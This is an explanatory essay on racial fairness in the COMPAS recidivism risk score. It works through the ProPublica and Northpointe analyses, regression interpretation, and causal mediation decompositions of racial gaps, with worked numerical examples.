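In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the size of the effect in practice. They built their own model of violent rearrest from the records of 3,377 Broward defendants, leaving out race. A single threshold that detained the riskiest 30 percent of defendants would detain 32 percent of the black defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, compared with 14 percent of the white ones. Equalising those rates while detaining the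 same number of people required a different threshold for each race. They estimated that 14 percent of the detainees would then be people whom the single threshold would have released, and that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7 percent.

Changes in false positive rates can also mislead. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagined prosecutors who begin to charge many black people with minor drug offences. If these new defendants pose little risk of violence and courts release them, the number of black defendants without a later violent arrest grows. The black false positive rate then falls, even though the policy has arguably harmed black people.

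The argument shows that unequal error rates do not prove unequal standards, but it does not show that the unequal errors are harmless. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives longer penalties to defendants rated higher-risk. If the higher rating added 12 months, black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average about 2.6 months more than their white counterparts, which is 12 months multiplied by the 21-point gap. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who had proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination, told ProPublica that without them one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues partly agreed. They wrote that because the errors fall disproportionately on black defendants, there is an obligation to look for policies that make errors less harmful, such as electronic monitoring in place of money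 bail.

### Why calibration is not enough

The example of groups A and B also shows a weakness in Northpointe's standard. Suppose that group B has the same mix of risks as group A, with 50 people at 20 percent and 50 at 60 percent, but the assessor ignores the information that distinguishes them and gives everyone in group B a score of 40 percent. The score is still calibrated, because 40 percent of the group will be arrested. The court releases all of group B, including the people at 60 percent, but detains people in group A with the same risk. An auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot tell this case from one in which everyone in group B really has a 40 percent risk.

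Corbett-Davies and colleagues described a decision-maker who uses this method to release every white defendant. The same method can also harm a group, as in redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that scores applicants only by postcode may predict defaults equally well for black and white applicants within each area, yet turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. This can happen unintentionally if a designer leaves out a useful predictor.

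Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 percent of the time. A score can therefore be about equally predictive for black and white defendants and still overstate the risk for women in both groups.

Error-rate balance can be manipulated in the same way. Corbett-Davies and Goel took a model of violent rearrest and made its scores for black defendants less precise by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal once the model's AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. The equal AUCs that Northpointe reported are some evidence that COMPAS does not discard much more information about one group than the other. But one group might be harder to predict than the other, so we also need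 to check which inputs the score uses and how it uses them.

### Where the base rates come from

All of these results start from a table of people, ratings and outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues stated that their theorem applies to such data "regardless of where they came from". It therefore holds whether base rates differ because of conduct or because of policing, and can't be used to tell which. Corbett-Davies and Goel attributed differences in reoffending partly to past social and economic discrimination, but thought it wrong to call an algorithm unfair for measuring them accurately.

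Base rates are not necessarily fixed, either. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) modelled people who change their behaviour in response to the penalties attached to a rating. In their model, an institution first randomises some ratings to equalise the error rates, then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend at the same rate. Error-rate balance and predictive parity can then both be met, but the same rating may carry a harsher penalty for one group than for the other.

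Chouldechova's identity gives a false positive rate of 45 percent for black defendants in Broward County, whether their higher base rate reflects heavier policing, poverty or anything else. Determining how much of the gap between black and white defendants is discrimination therefore requires a causal analysis of what produced it.

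## Does race still matter once age and criminal record are held fixed?

The comparisons so far are between all black and all white defendants in Broward County, but the two groups also differ in age and criminal record. ProPublica tried to control for these differences with a logistic regression.

### From a coefficient to "45 percent more likely"

The regression covered 6,172 defendants of all races, and its outcome was a medium or high score as opposed to a low one. The reporters controlled for sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. Leaving out the terms for other racial groups, they estimated

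$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = -1.526 + 0.477\,\text{Black} + 0.269\,\text{Priors} + 1.308\,\text{Under 25} - 1.356\,\text{Over 45} + 0.221\,\text{Female} - 0.311\,\text{Misdemeanour} + 0.686\,\text{Rearrest}$$

where $q$ is the probability of a higher-risk rating. Apart from priors, which is a count, each variable is 1 if the description fits the defendant and 0 if it does not.

The race coefficient of 0.477 is a difference in log odds. Since $e^{0.477} \approx 1.61$, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 1.61 times as high for a black defendant as for a white defendant with the same values on the model's other variables. Being black raised the odds about as much as 1.8 extra prior offences, which is 0.477 divided by the coefficient for priors.

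An odds ratio of 1.61 does not mean that a higher rating was 61 percent more likely. To get a statement about probability, the reporters set every other variable to zero. That describes a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no priors and no later arrest. If he is white, his log odds are −1.526, which is a probability of 17.9 percent. If he is black, they are −1.049, or 25.9 percent. The second probability is 1.45 times the first, and this is where "45 percent more likely" comes from. (The false positive rate of 45 percent is a separate figure.)

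ProPublica applied the 45 percent to black defendants in general, but it holds only for this reference defendant. For a man under 25 with a felony charge, three priors and a later arrest, the same equation gives a 78 percent chance of the higher rating if he is white and 85 percent if he is black. That is a relative increase of 9 percent, although the odds ratio is still 1.61. ProPublica's 77 percent figure for the violence score also holds only for the reference defendant, whose probability of the higher rating is 9.6 percent if white and 17.0 percent if black.

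Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the coefficient on race must reflect some other difference between black and white defendants with the same values on ProPublica's controls. The regression omits some of the score's inputs, such as drug problems and the vocational and educational scale, and it may model the inputs it does include incorrectly.

### The reverse regression

Northpointe called ProPublica's model a "reverse" regression and said it was misspecified. The usual test of a risk score predicts rearrest from the score, whereas ProPublica had predicted the score from rearrest and other variables. Flores and colleagues likewise thought the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables, since the score comes before the arrest. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to the score among otherwise similar people, not trying to predict who would reoffend.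 This answers the charge of confusion, since a regression can describe an association without following the order of events, but it does not settle which comparison is the better test for bias.

The evidence favours Northpointe when the test is whether race still predicts new arrests after accounting for the COMPAS score. With age and sex held fixed, Flores and colleagues found that the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adding the COMPAS decile lowered this ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. For violent arrests, the ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.24, which was also not significant. The coefficients of ProPublica's model of the time to a new arrest imply that black defendants had new arrests at 1.32 times the white rate in the low band, 1.11 times in the medium band and 1.09 times in the high band.

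In the Broward data, COMPAS looks too harsh on black defendants when we compare people with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants were rated higher risk, against 23 percent of white defendants. But COMPAS looks slightly too lenient on black defendants when we compare people with the same rating, since 63 percent of the black defendants rated higher risk had a new arrest, against 59 percent of the white defendants.

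The same puzzle had come up in disputes over pay. An analyst can compare the salaries of equally qualified men and women, or the qualifications of equally paid men and women. Birnbaum (1985) described a model in which sex has no direct effect on salary, but neither salary nor measured qualifications perfectly reflects the quality of someone's work. In that model, women earn less than men with the same qualifications, but they also have lower qualifications than men with the same salary.

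An invented example shows how this can happen with a risk score. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Some people's circumstances give them a 60 percent chance of a new arrest, and everyone else has a 20 percent chance. Group A has 500 people with the higher chance, and group B has 250. A tool sorts people into the two types correctly 80 percent of the time in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
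|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk rating, among people with a new arrest | 65% | 50% |
| Higher-risk rating, among people with no new arrest | 40% | 29% |
| New arrest, among people rated higher risk | 52% | 43% |
| New arrest, among people rated low risk | 28% | 23% |

The pattern matches the one in Broward County, even though the tool treats people with the same chance of arrest identically. Because the rating and the outcome are both imperfect signs of a person's true risk, holding either one fixed does not hold risk fixed. For example, of the people with no new arrest, a third in group A had a 60 percent chance of arrest, compared with a seventh in group B.

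Now suppose the tool is biased, wrongly flagging 30 percent of the lower-chance people in group A but still only 20 percent of those in group B. Among people rated higher risk, 49 percent of group A and 43 percent of group B would have a new arrest. Among those rated low risk, 29 and 23 percent would. Northpointe's comparison alone would still suggest that the tool was, if anything, lenient towards group A. So ProPublica's comparison can suggest bias where there is none, and Northpointe's can miss bias that exists. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare draw the same lesson from the economist Goldberger's *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (1984), that neither direction of comparison is more correct until one knows what process generated the data.

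The two comparisons give opposite results for race but agree for sex, so the evidence is stronger for sex. In ProPublica's regression, women were 19 percent more likely than comparable men to get a higher rating, again for the reference defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women reoffended less often than men with the same score. Both comparisons suggest that COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County, which did not use the version Northpointe offers for women.

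### How COMPAS uses age

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argued that ProPublica's three age bands were too crude a control for age, and that this might explain part or all of the race coefficient.

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out from the Broward data how the secret COMPAS formula uses age. According to Northpointe's guide, the score falls in a straight line as age rises. Every input other than current age and age at first arrest can only raise the score. A person with no record before the current arrest, and the least risky answers to everything else, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide is right, a graph of scores against age should have a straight lower edge, but the edge they found was curved. Along it, the general score fell by about 0.056 of a raw point per year up to age 33, 0.033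 per year up to about 50, and 0.021 per year after that. The violence score fell by 0.205 per year up to about 22 and much more slowly after that.

By these estimates, a 25-year-old scores nearly 0.9 of a raw point higher than a 45-year-old with the same answers. That gap is wider than the medium band in the guide's composite norm group, yet ProPublica's regression puts both people in the same age band. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data. If black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants within the same age band, some of the effect of youth will appear in the regression as an effect of race.

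Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated age component from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and that of their best model from 0.521 to 0.506. They judged this negligible and concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" given age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.

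However, prediction error is a poor guide to the size of a gap between groups. If two groups of equal size differ by an average of $d$, a model that ignores the difference has a mean squared error larger by $d^2/4$. The improvement in the linear model corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.22 raw points, roughly a third of the medium band. This figure is rough because the sample also included people of other races, but a difference of that size could move many people near a cutoff into a different band. The paper gives good reason to distrust the exact value of 0.477, but much weaker reason to think that a correct age term would reduce it to zero.

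Any remaining difference need not come from race itself, because Rudin and colleagues did not have the 12 questionnaire items on work and schooling or the 10 on drug use. They expected the scales based on these items to be highly correlated with race. One of the questions is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company that the guide's description of the violence score was "clearly informal", and that a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues quoted this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). They pointed out that the description was an equation, and took the reply to mean that the formula may transform age. If so, the reply supports their account of age, although it rejects their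 reading of the guide.

The company also objected to how Rudin and colleagues had tested their reconstruction. It said that their check that age no longer mattered after the subtraction used models that still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an influence of age at first arrest and found none. The company also said that they had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history. This weakens their original paper's surprising claim that the score depends little on a person's record.

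### Rearrest over a longer period

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) offers a more recent version of Northpointe's comparison, which holds the score fixed and looks at what happens next. The study followed 8,690 black and white defendants from their first release until a new arrest. Some went back into custody for another reason, such as a missed probation meeting, or reached the end of the data without a new arrest. Their records show only that no new arrest had happened by then. Survival analysis, a set of methods for such incomplete records, uses each person's information up to the day it stops.

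Within each COMPAS band, Han and colleagues compared the shares of black and white defendants who still had no new arrest. For each day with an arrest, they calculated how many of that day's arrests would involve white defendants if race made no difference. They kept a running total of the differences between the actual and expected numbers, and recorded the furthest this total got from zero. To see how large a departure chance would produce, they shuffled the race labels within the band 2,000 times, repeating the calculation each time.

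In the low band, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one. Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants, and the gap became statistically detectable 270 days after release. At its widest, the gap in the share with a new arrest was 6.5 percentage points. After adjustment for further demographic and charge characteristics, black defendants in this band had new arrests at 1.25 times the rate of white defendants (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43). The test detected no gap in the medium and high bands.

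The low-band result withstood several checks. Han and colleagues still found a gap when they compared people with the same decile score, to test whether the result arose because black defendants in the low band had more 3s and 4s and fewer 1s and 2s. To allow for errors in the scores, they also moved a random tenth of the black defendants from low to medium and a tenth of the white defendants from medium to low, and the gap remained.

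The absence of a detected gap in the other bands is weaker evidence. The high band contains only 396 white defendants, compared with 2,362 in the low band. Without allowing for differences in follow-up time, the counts give these shares with a new arrest:

| COMPAS band | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 35.6% | 31.5% |
| High | 39.8% | 37.1% |

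The difference in the medium band is nearly as large as the one in the low band, and a larger sample might have made it detectable. The 270-day figure also depends on sample size, and does not mean that black and white defendants had the same outcomes for nine months and then diverged.

Han and colleagues interpret the gap with a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables influence which. Their diagram has no arrow from race to the time of rearrest, which means they assume that race does not directly bring a new arrest sooner, given someone's score band and social context. Context covers everything else that might matter, such as housing, work and neighbourhood, and they treat it as associated with race without saying that either causes the other. If context had no direct influence on the timing of arrests or returns to custody, black and white defendants in the same band would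 have matching records. The records in the low band did not match, so Han and colleagues conclude that context does have a direct influence.

The Broward data do not record housing, employment or support after release, so the test cannot identify which part of the context is responsible. Han and colleagues consider unequal access to such support a plausible explanation, and cite research in which neighbourhood disadvantage raised recidivism mainly among people at low individual risk. They also allow that police may watch some released people more closely than others. If unequal support explains the gap, the gap reflects a difference in conduct, but closer policing could produce it even if conduct were the same.

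A gap can also arise from facts that were already true at the time of the rating, rather than from anything that happens after release. In the invented example above, 28 percent of low-rated people in group A and 23 percent in group B had a new arrest because the tool missed some of those facts. Any imperfect score is likely to leave a gap like this between groups with different base rates. The finding shows that COMPAS is an incomplete summary of risk, but that is not enough to establish Han and colleagues' case for better support after release.

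### What it means to control for a record

All of these analyses hold some variables fixed, and the meaning of the result depends on how those variables are related to race. Age is a fairly simple case because being black does not change how old someone is. Comparing people of the same age therefore removes a difference that race did not produce.

Prior offences are a harder case because they can depend on policing as well as behaviour. Suppose a black man and a white man, both 30, have behaved in the same way and now face the same felony charge. Police patrol the black man's neighbourhood more heavily, so he has two priors and the white man has none. If neither is later arrested, ProPublica's equation gives the black man a 37.5 percent chance of a higher-risk rating and the white man 17.9 percent, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Controlling for priors means comparing the black man with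 a white man who also has two, whose chance is 27.1 percent, so the gap shrinks to about 10 points. This removes the other half of the gap, even though in this example it came from heavier policing of black neighbourhoods. In causal frameworks, that half would count as an indirect effect of race.

If the black man's two priors had nothing to do with his race, the white man with two priors would be the right comparison and the relevant gap would be 10 points. ProPublica also held later rearrest fixed, which raises the same difficulty because heavier policing can produce new arrests as well as old ones. The regression can't show whether race influenced the arrests, because its coefficients are the same either way. An analyst has to decide that before choosing between 10 points and 20.

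## How do causal frameworks split a racial gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts?

The gap between the 30-year-old black man with two priors and the 30-year-old white man with none is about 20 percentage points. To split it, an analyst has to consider a case in between, such as a white man with two priors or a black man with none. Causal frameworks define these cases exactly and average them over whole groups of defendants.

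### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

Most of these frameworks start from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describes how each variable gets its value. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, list its four parts: the observed variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution for the background variables. A small model of a risk score could be

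$$X = f_X(U_X) \qquad W = f_W(X, U_W) \qquad Y = f_Y(X, W, U_Y)$$

where $X$ is race (0 for white, 1 for black), $W$ is the criminal record (0 for short, 1 for long), and $Y$ is 1 for a high score. Each $U$ is a background variable. For example, $U_W$ covers everything apart from race that affects a person's record, including their conduct.

The causal diagram of such a model has an arrow from one variable to another, such as from race to record, whenever the first appears in the second's equation. A missing arrow means that the first variable has no direct influence on the second, while an arrow means only that it may have one.

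Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate such a model with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. In their simplified version, being male raises the chance of applying to a science department by $\lambda$, applying to science raises the chance of admission by $\beta$, and being male directly raises the chance of admission by $\alpha$. The gap is then $\alpha + \lambda\beta$. A 14-point gap could come entirely from the choice of department ($\alpha = 0$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.7$) or entirely from a direct preference for men ($\alpha = 0.14$, $\beta = 0$), and the overall admission rates are not enough to determine which.

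An *intervention* replaces one equation in the model with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention $do(X=1)$ sets everyone's race to black, and the remaining equations then determine each person's new record and score. This differs from selecting the black defendants in a dataset, who may also be younger than the white defendants for reasons unrelated to any effect of race. Some critics doubt that changing a person's race has a clear meaning.

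A *counterfactual* applies an intervention to a particular person while keeping their background variables the same. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation in three steps: work out which background values fit what we know about the person, make the intervention, and recompute the outcome.

Suppose that $U_W$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that a white person has a long record if $U_W$ is below 0.3 and a black person if it is below 0.6. A white defendant with a short record must have a value above 0.3. Had he been black, he would have had a long record if his value was below 0.6, which has a probability of 0.3 out of 0.7, or 43 percent. If instead one background factor determined his record as a white man and an unrelated factor determined the record he would have as a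 black man, this probability would be 60 percent. Yet in both models, 30 percent of white people and 60 percent of black people would have long records. Claims about one person therefore need more detailed assumptions than claims about group averages, which most causal analyses of fairness report.

### The standard fairness model

Drawing a full diagram means taking a position on every pair of variables. To reduce this work, Plečko and Bareinboim use a template called the *standard fairness model*, which sorts the variables into four groups. They applied it to the Broward County data as follows:

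| Symbol | Role | Variables in the COMPAS example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Protected attribute | Race |
| Z | Confounders, which are associated with race but not caused by it | Age and sex |
| W | Mediators, which race may influence | Juvenile offences, prior offences, degree of the charge |
| Y | Outcome | High-risk classification |

Race and the confounders each have arrows to the mediators and the score, and the mediators have arrows to the score. A two-headed arrow between race and the confounders represents an association from some outside source. The analyst need not say whether juvenile offences lead to later ones, because both are mediators. The template assumes that the four groups have no other hidden common causes.

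The analyst still has to decide which group each variable belongs to. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives birthplace as an example of a confounder and prior criminal records as an example of a mediator. It treats records as a mediator because a judge may be stricter with black defendants for the same conduct. If records were a confounder, the indirect effect would disappear.

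What counts as a direct effect also depends on the diagram, because a direct effect is any effect that does not pass through the listed mediators. A diagram containing every input to the COMPAS formula would have no arrow directly from race to the score. But if race influences questionnaire answers that are missing from the public data, an analysis of those data will count race's effect through those answers as direct.

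### Natural direct and indirect effects

A common way to estimate a direct effect is to adjust for the mediating variable, as ProPublica's regression did for prior offences. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) that this adjustment can give a biased estimate, and that an experiment that randomises only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also defined a *pure direct effect* and a *total indirect effect*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later adopted the same definitions under the name *natural effects*, according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018).

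In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl expressed them with nested counterfactuals, which place one hypothetical inside another. Write $W_0$ for the record a person would have if white, and $W_1$ for the record the same person would have if black. Then $Y_{1,W_0}$ is the score the person would get if they were black but had the record they would have had as a white person. The natural effects compare such scores with the score for a white person with a white person's record:

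$$\text{NDE} = P(Y_{1,W_0}=1) - P(Y_{0,W_0}=1)$$

$$\text{NIE} = P(Y_{0,W_1}=1) - P(Y_{0,W_0}=1)$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in the score when race changes but the record stays as it would have been under the original race. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change in the score when the record changes to what it would have been under the other race but race stays the same in the equation for the score.

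Pearl explained direct and indirect effects with an example about hiring. The direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men instead acquired the same qualifications as women. For a risk score, the direct effect is how much white defendants' scores would change if they were scored as though they were black, and the indirect effect is how much their scores would change if they instead had the records they would have had as black people.

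Nobody can observe $Y_{1,W_0}$, because no one is both black and in possession of the record they would have had as a white person. Under assumptions about hidden common causes, however, its average depends only on quantities in ordinary data. In the simplest case, with no confounders, Pearl's *mediation formula* gives

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_w \big[P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1,w) - P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0,w)\big]\,P(w\mid X{=}0)$$

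$$\text{NIE} = \sum_w P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0,w)\,\big[P(w\mid X{=}1) - P(w\mid X{=}0)\big]$$

The analyst calculates the direct effect by finding the racial gap in scores for each type of record and averaging those gaps, weighted by how common each type is among white defendants. The analyst calculates the indirect effect by holding fixed white defendants' chance of a high score for each type of record and changing only how common each type is.

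### An invented example

Suppose that there are no confounders and that defendants have either a short or a long record:

| | Long record | High score with a short record | High score with a long record | High score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 30% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Black defendants | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The overall figures are weighted averages: $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.32$ for white defendants and $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.60$ for black defendants. The gap is 28 percentage points.

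The mediation formula combines one group's records with the other group's scoring, which is the chance of a high score for each type of record. With white defendants' records and black defendants' scoring, the rate of high scores is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.45$. With black defendants' records and white defendants' scoring, it is $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.44$.

| High scores | White defendants' records | Black defendants' records |
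|---|---|---|
| White defendants' scoring | 32% | 44% |
| Black defendants' scoring | 45% | 60% |

There are two ways to get from 32 to 60 percent. Changing the scoring first adds 13 points, and then changing the records adds 15. Changing the records first adds 12 points, and then changing the scoring adds 16. The direct part is therefore 13 or 16 points and the indirect part 15 or 12, depending on the order, even though the data are the same and contain no sampling error.

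The two answers differ because race and record interact. Being black adds 10 points to the chance of a high score for someone with a short record and 20 points for someone with a long one. Long records are more common among black defendants, so the direct effect is larger when the analyst averages it over their records. The 3-point difference is the extra 10 points for a long record multiplied by the 30-point gap in how common long records are.

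These 3 points depend on the direct and indirect effects of race together, so they do not clearly belong to either part. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) calls the choice between the two splits "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts, because it amounts to choosing which part includes the interaction.

Pearl's two effects both start from white defendants, which gives 13 and 12 points and leaves the interaction out. He therefore stated the sum with one of the changes reversed:

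$$\text{total effect} = \text{NDE}_{0\to1} - \text{NIE}_{1\to0} = 0.13 - (-0.15) = 0.28$$

The reversed indirect effect is the change in the rate of high scores when defendants are still scored as black but their records change from black to white. The rate falls from 60 to 45 percent, so the effect is −15 points, and subtracting it adds 15 points to the total.

The term "natural indirect effect" also has more than one definition. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it with the treatment present, which in this example means with black defendants' scoring, and mentions Pearl's version as an alternative. Two analysts could therefore correctly report different natural indirect effects, 15 points and 12 points, from the same table.

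### How much the choice matters

When the interaction is strong, the choice can determine the whole result. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells Pearl's example of a drug that activates a protein. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect without the other, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

A risk score could behave in the same way. Suppose half of black defendants and no white defendants have long records, and only black defendants with long records get high scores. The gap in high scores is then 50 percentage points. If we first score white defendants by the rule used for black defendants, their scores don't change because none of them have long records, so the entire gap counts as indirect. If we instead start by giving half of white defendants long records, their scores still don't change because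 the rule for white defendants doesn't depend on records, so the entire gap counts as direct.

One way to choose is to ask which reform matters in practice. Pearl points out that if a law stopped employers from learning applicants' sex, any remaining difference in hiring would be an indirect effect. In the example with the 28-point gap, the remaining gap would be 12 points if an agency applied white defendants' scoring to everyone, and 15 points if it applied black defendants' scoring to everyone.

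The direct effect of 16 points is more relevant to a complaint by black defendants. It compares the scores they received with the scores they would have received as white people with the same records. Pearl connects his definition with an employment ruling under which a court must decide whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had stayed the same. For black defendants, this test keeps their own records fixed. The 13-point figure measures how white defendants' scores would change if they were scored as black.

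Analysts can also avoid choosing between the possible versions. Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over them, which here would give 14.5 points for the direct effect and 13.5 for the indirect one. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, prefers to report the interaction separately, which gives 13 points for the direct effect, 12 for the indirect effect and 3 for the interaction. This is more informative than an average because it shows how much of the gap could be counted as either direct or indirect.

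Plečko also proposes testing whether the estimated interaction differs significantly from zero. If it doesn't, the analyst can drop it and use a simpler split. He tested ten public datasets for five kinds of interaction each. Ten of the 50 results were significant at the 5 percent level, none of them in the 7,214 COMPAS records. The COMPAS results are only modest reassurance about the dispute, because his outcome was rearrest, not the risk score, and he notes that more powerful tests are possible.

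Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale. In the invented example, being black raises the chance of a high score by 20 percentage points for people with long records and by 10 for people with short ones, but it multiplies the chance by 1.33 for long records and 1.5 for short ones. In ProPublica's regression, the odds ratio for race is the same for every record, but the racial gap is 8.0 percentage points for the man with no priors and 10.4 for the man with two. The gap between the two 30-year-olds therefore splits into 8.0 direct and 11.6 indirect points if the direct part is measured at no priors, or 10.4 and 9.2 if it is measured at two.

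### Fixing everyone's record at the same value

A *controlled direct effect* compares the races after an intervention that gives everyone the same record. If $w$ is the chosen record, it is

$$\text{CDE}(w) = P(Y_{1,w}=1) - P(Y_{0,w}=1)$$

In the invented example, this is 10 points if everyone has a short record and 20 if everyone has a long one. The natural direct effects are averages of these two figures, weighted by the shares of short and long records. Using white defendants' shares gives $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 13$ points, and using black defendants' shares gives $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 20 = 16$ points.

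Pearl calls controlled effects prescriptive, since they concern a policy that sets the mediator, and natural effects descriptive, since they leave the mediator at the level it would have had anyway. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug there would be no aspirin. But it does have a controlled direct effect if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug. Similarly, an agency that planned to score everyone as if they had a short criminal record would want to know the controlled effect of 10 points. Someone trying to explain the existing gap would need the natural effects.

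Controlled effects are easier to study because they do not require anyone to have a record from a different hypothetical world. An experimenter who could randomise both the exposure and the mediator could measure them. However, they have no indirect counterpart, because holding variables constant can block the indirect route but not the direct one. Subtracting the controlled effect from the total does not give an indirect effect either. The remainder is 18 points if everyone has a short record and 8 if everyone has a long one, whereas the effect that passes through the record is 12 or 15 points.

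The statistician Tyler VanderWeele accounts for this difference with a four-way split, as explained in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. With a short record as the reference, the 28 points consist of:

- 10 points of controlled direct effect
- 3 points because some defendants would have long records even if they were white, and race matters more for people with long records
- 3 points because race both lengthens records and matters more when records are long
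- 12 points of indirect effect under white defendants' scoring

If a long record is the reference, the first two figures become 20 and −7, while the others stay the same.

### Adding confounders

The analysis so far has left out variables such as age, which can create a gap without being an effect of race. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, give an example in which such a variable explains the entire gap. A company hires only highly educated people. In the imagined society, education makes people less religious, so the company hires fewer believers. Religion doesn't affect hiring, either directly or through where applicants live, and in their simulation the usual measures of causal effects were all about zero. An analyst therefore needs a third, *spurious* part to explain the observed gap.

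Zhang and Bareinboim proved that the observed gap always satisfies the following equation, which they call the causal explanation formula:

$$P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0) = \text{DE}_{0,1} - \text{IE}_{1,0} - \text{SE}_{1,0}$$

The three terms are the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects:

$$\text{DE}_{0,1} = P(Y_{1,W_0}{=}1\mid X{=}0) - P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0)$$

$$\text{IE}_{1,0} = P(Y_{1,W_0}{=}1\mid X{=}0) - P(Y_1{=}1\mid X{=}0)$$

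$$\text{SE}_{1,0} = P(Y_1{=}1\mid X{=}0) - P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)$$

Here $Y_1$ is the score a person would have if they were black and had the record they would have had as a black person. The condition $X=0$ means the average is over people who are actually white, and the calculation leaves their ages unchanged.

To see the formula at work, add age to the invented example. Half of black defendants and 30 percent of white defendants are under 25. Being under 25 adds 10 points to the chance of a high score, whatever the person's race or record, and has no effect on the record. The earlier percentages now apply to people aged 25 or over. High scores then go to 65 percent of black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants, so the observed gap is 30 points. The formula crosses it in three steps:

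| Group of people | High scores | Change |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | 35% | |
| The same people, scored as black | 48% | 13 (direct) |
| The same people, with the records they would have had as black people | 63% | 15 (indirect) |
| Black defendants as they are | 65% | 2 (spurious) |

The last step replaces one group of defendants with the other. Race is now set to black in every equation for both groups, so the only remaining difference is that the black defendants are younger on average. If age also affected criminal records, the spurious part would include age's effect through the record too.

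The formula has minus signs because the direct effect measures a change from white to black, while the indirect and spurious effects measure changes from black to white, as the order of the subscripts shows. In the example, $\text{IE}_{1,0}$ is 0.48 minus 0.63, or −0.15, and $\text{SE}_{1,0}$ is 0.63 minus 0.65, or −0.02. The formula gives $0.13 - (-0.15) - (-0.02) = 0.30$. Because the indirect effect is subtracted, a negative value widens the gap.

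Zhang and Bareinboim also give a second version of the formula, which changes the confounders first, then the records and finally the scoring. This version gives 2 spurious, 12 indirect and 16 direct points. If all the relationships are linear and free of interactions, both versions give the same answer, and the three parts add up without reversed signs.

To estimate the parts under the standard fairness model, an analyst can calculate every row of the table from one expression:

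$$H(a,b,c) = \sum_{z,w} P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}a,w,z)\;P(w\mid X{=}b,z)\;P(z\mid X{=}c)$$

$H(a,b,c)$ is the rate of high scores in a mixed population that has the scoring of group $a$, the records of group $b$ and the confounders of group $c$. The table starts at $H(0,0,0)$ and goes through $H(1,0,0)$ and $H(1,1,0)$ to $H(1,1,1)$. The analyst can estimate each conditional probability used to compute $H$ with a regression or another statistical method.

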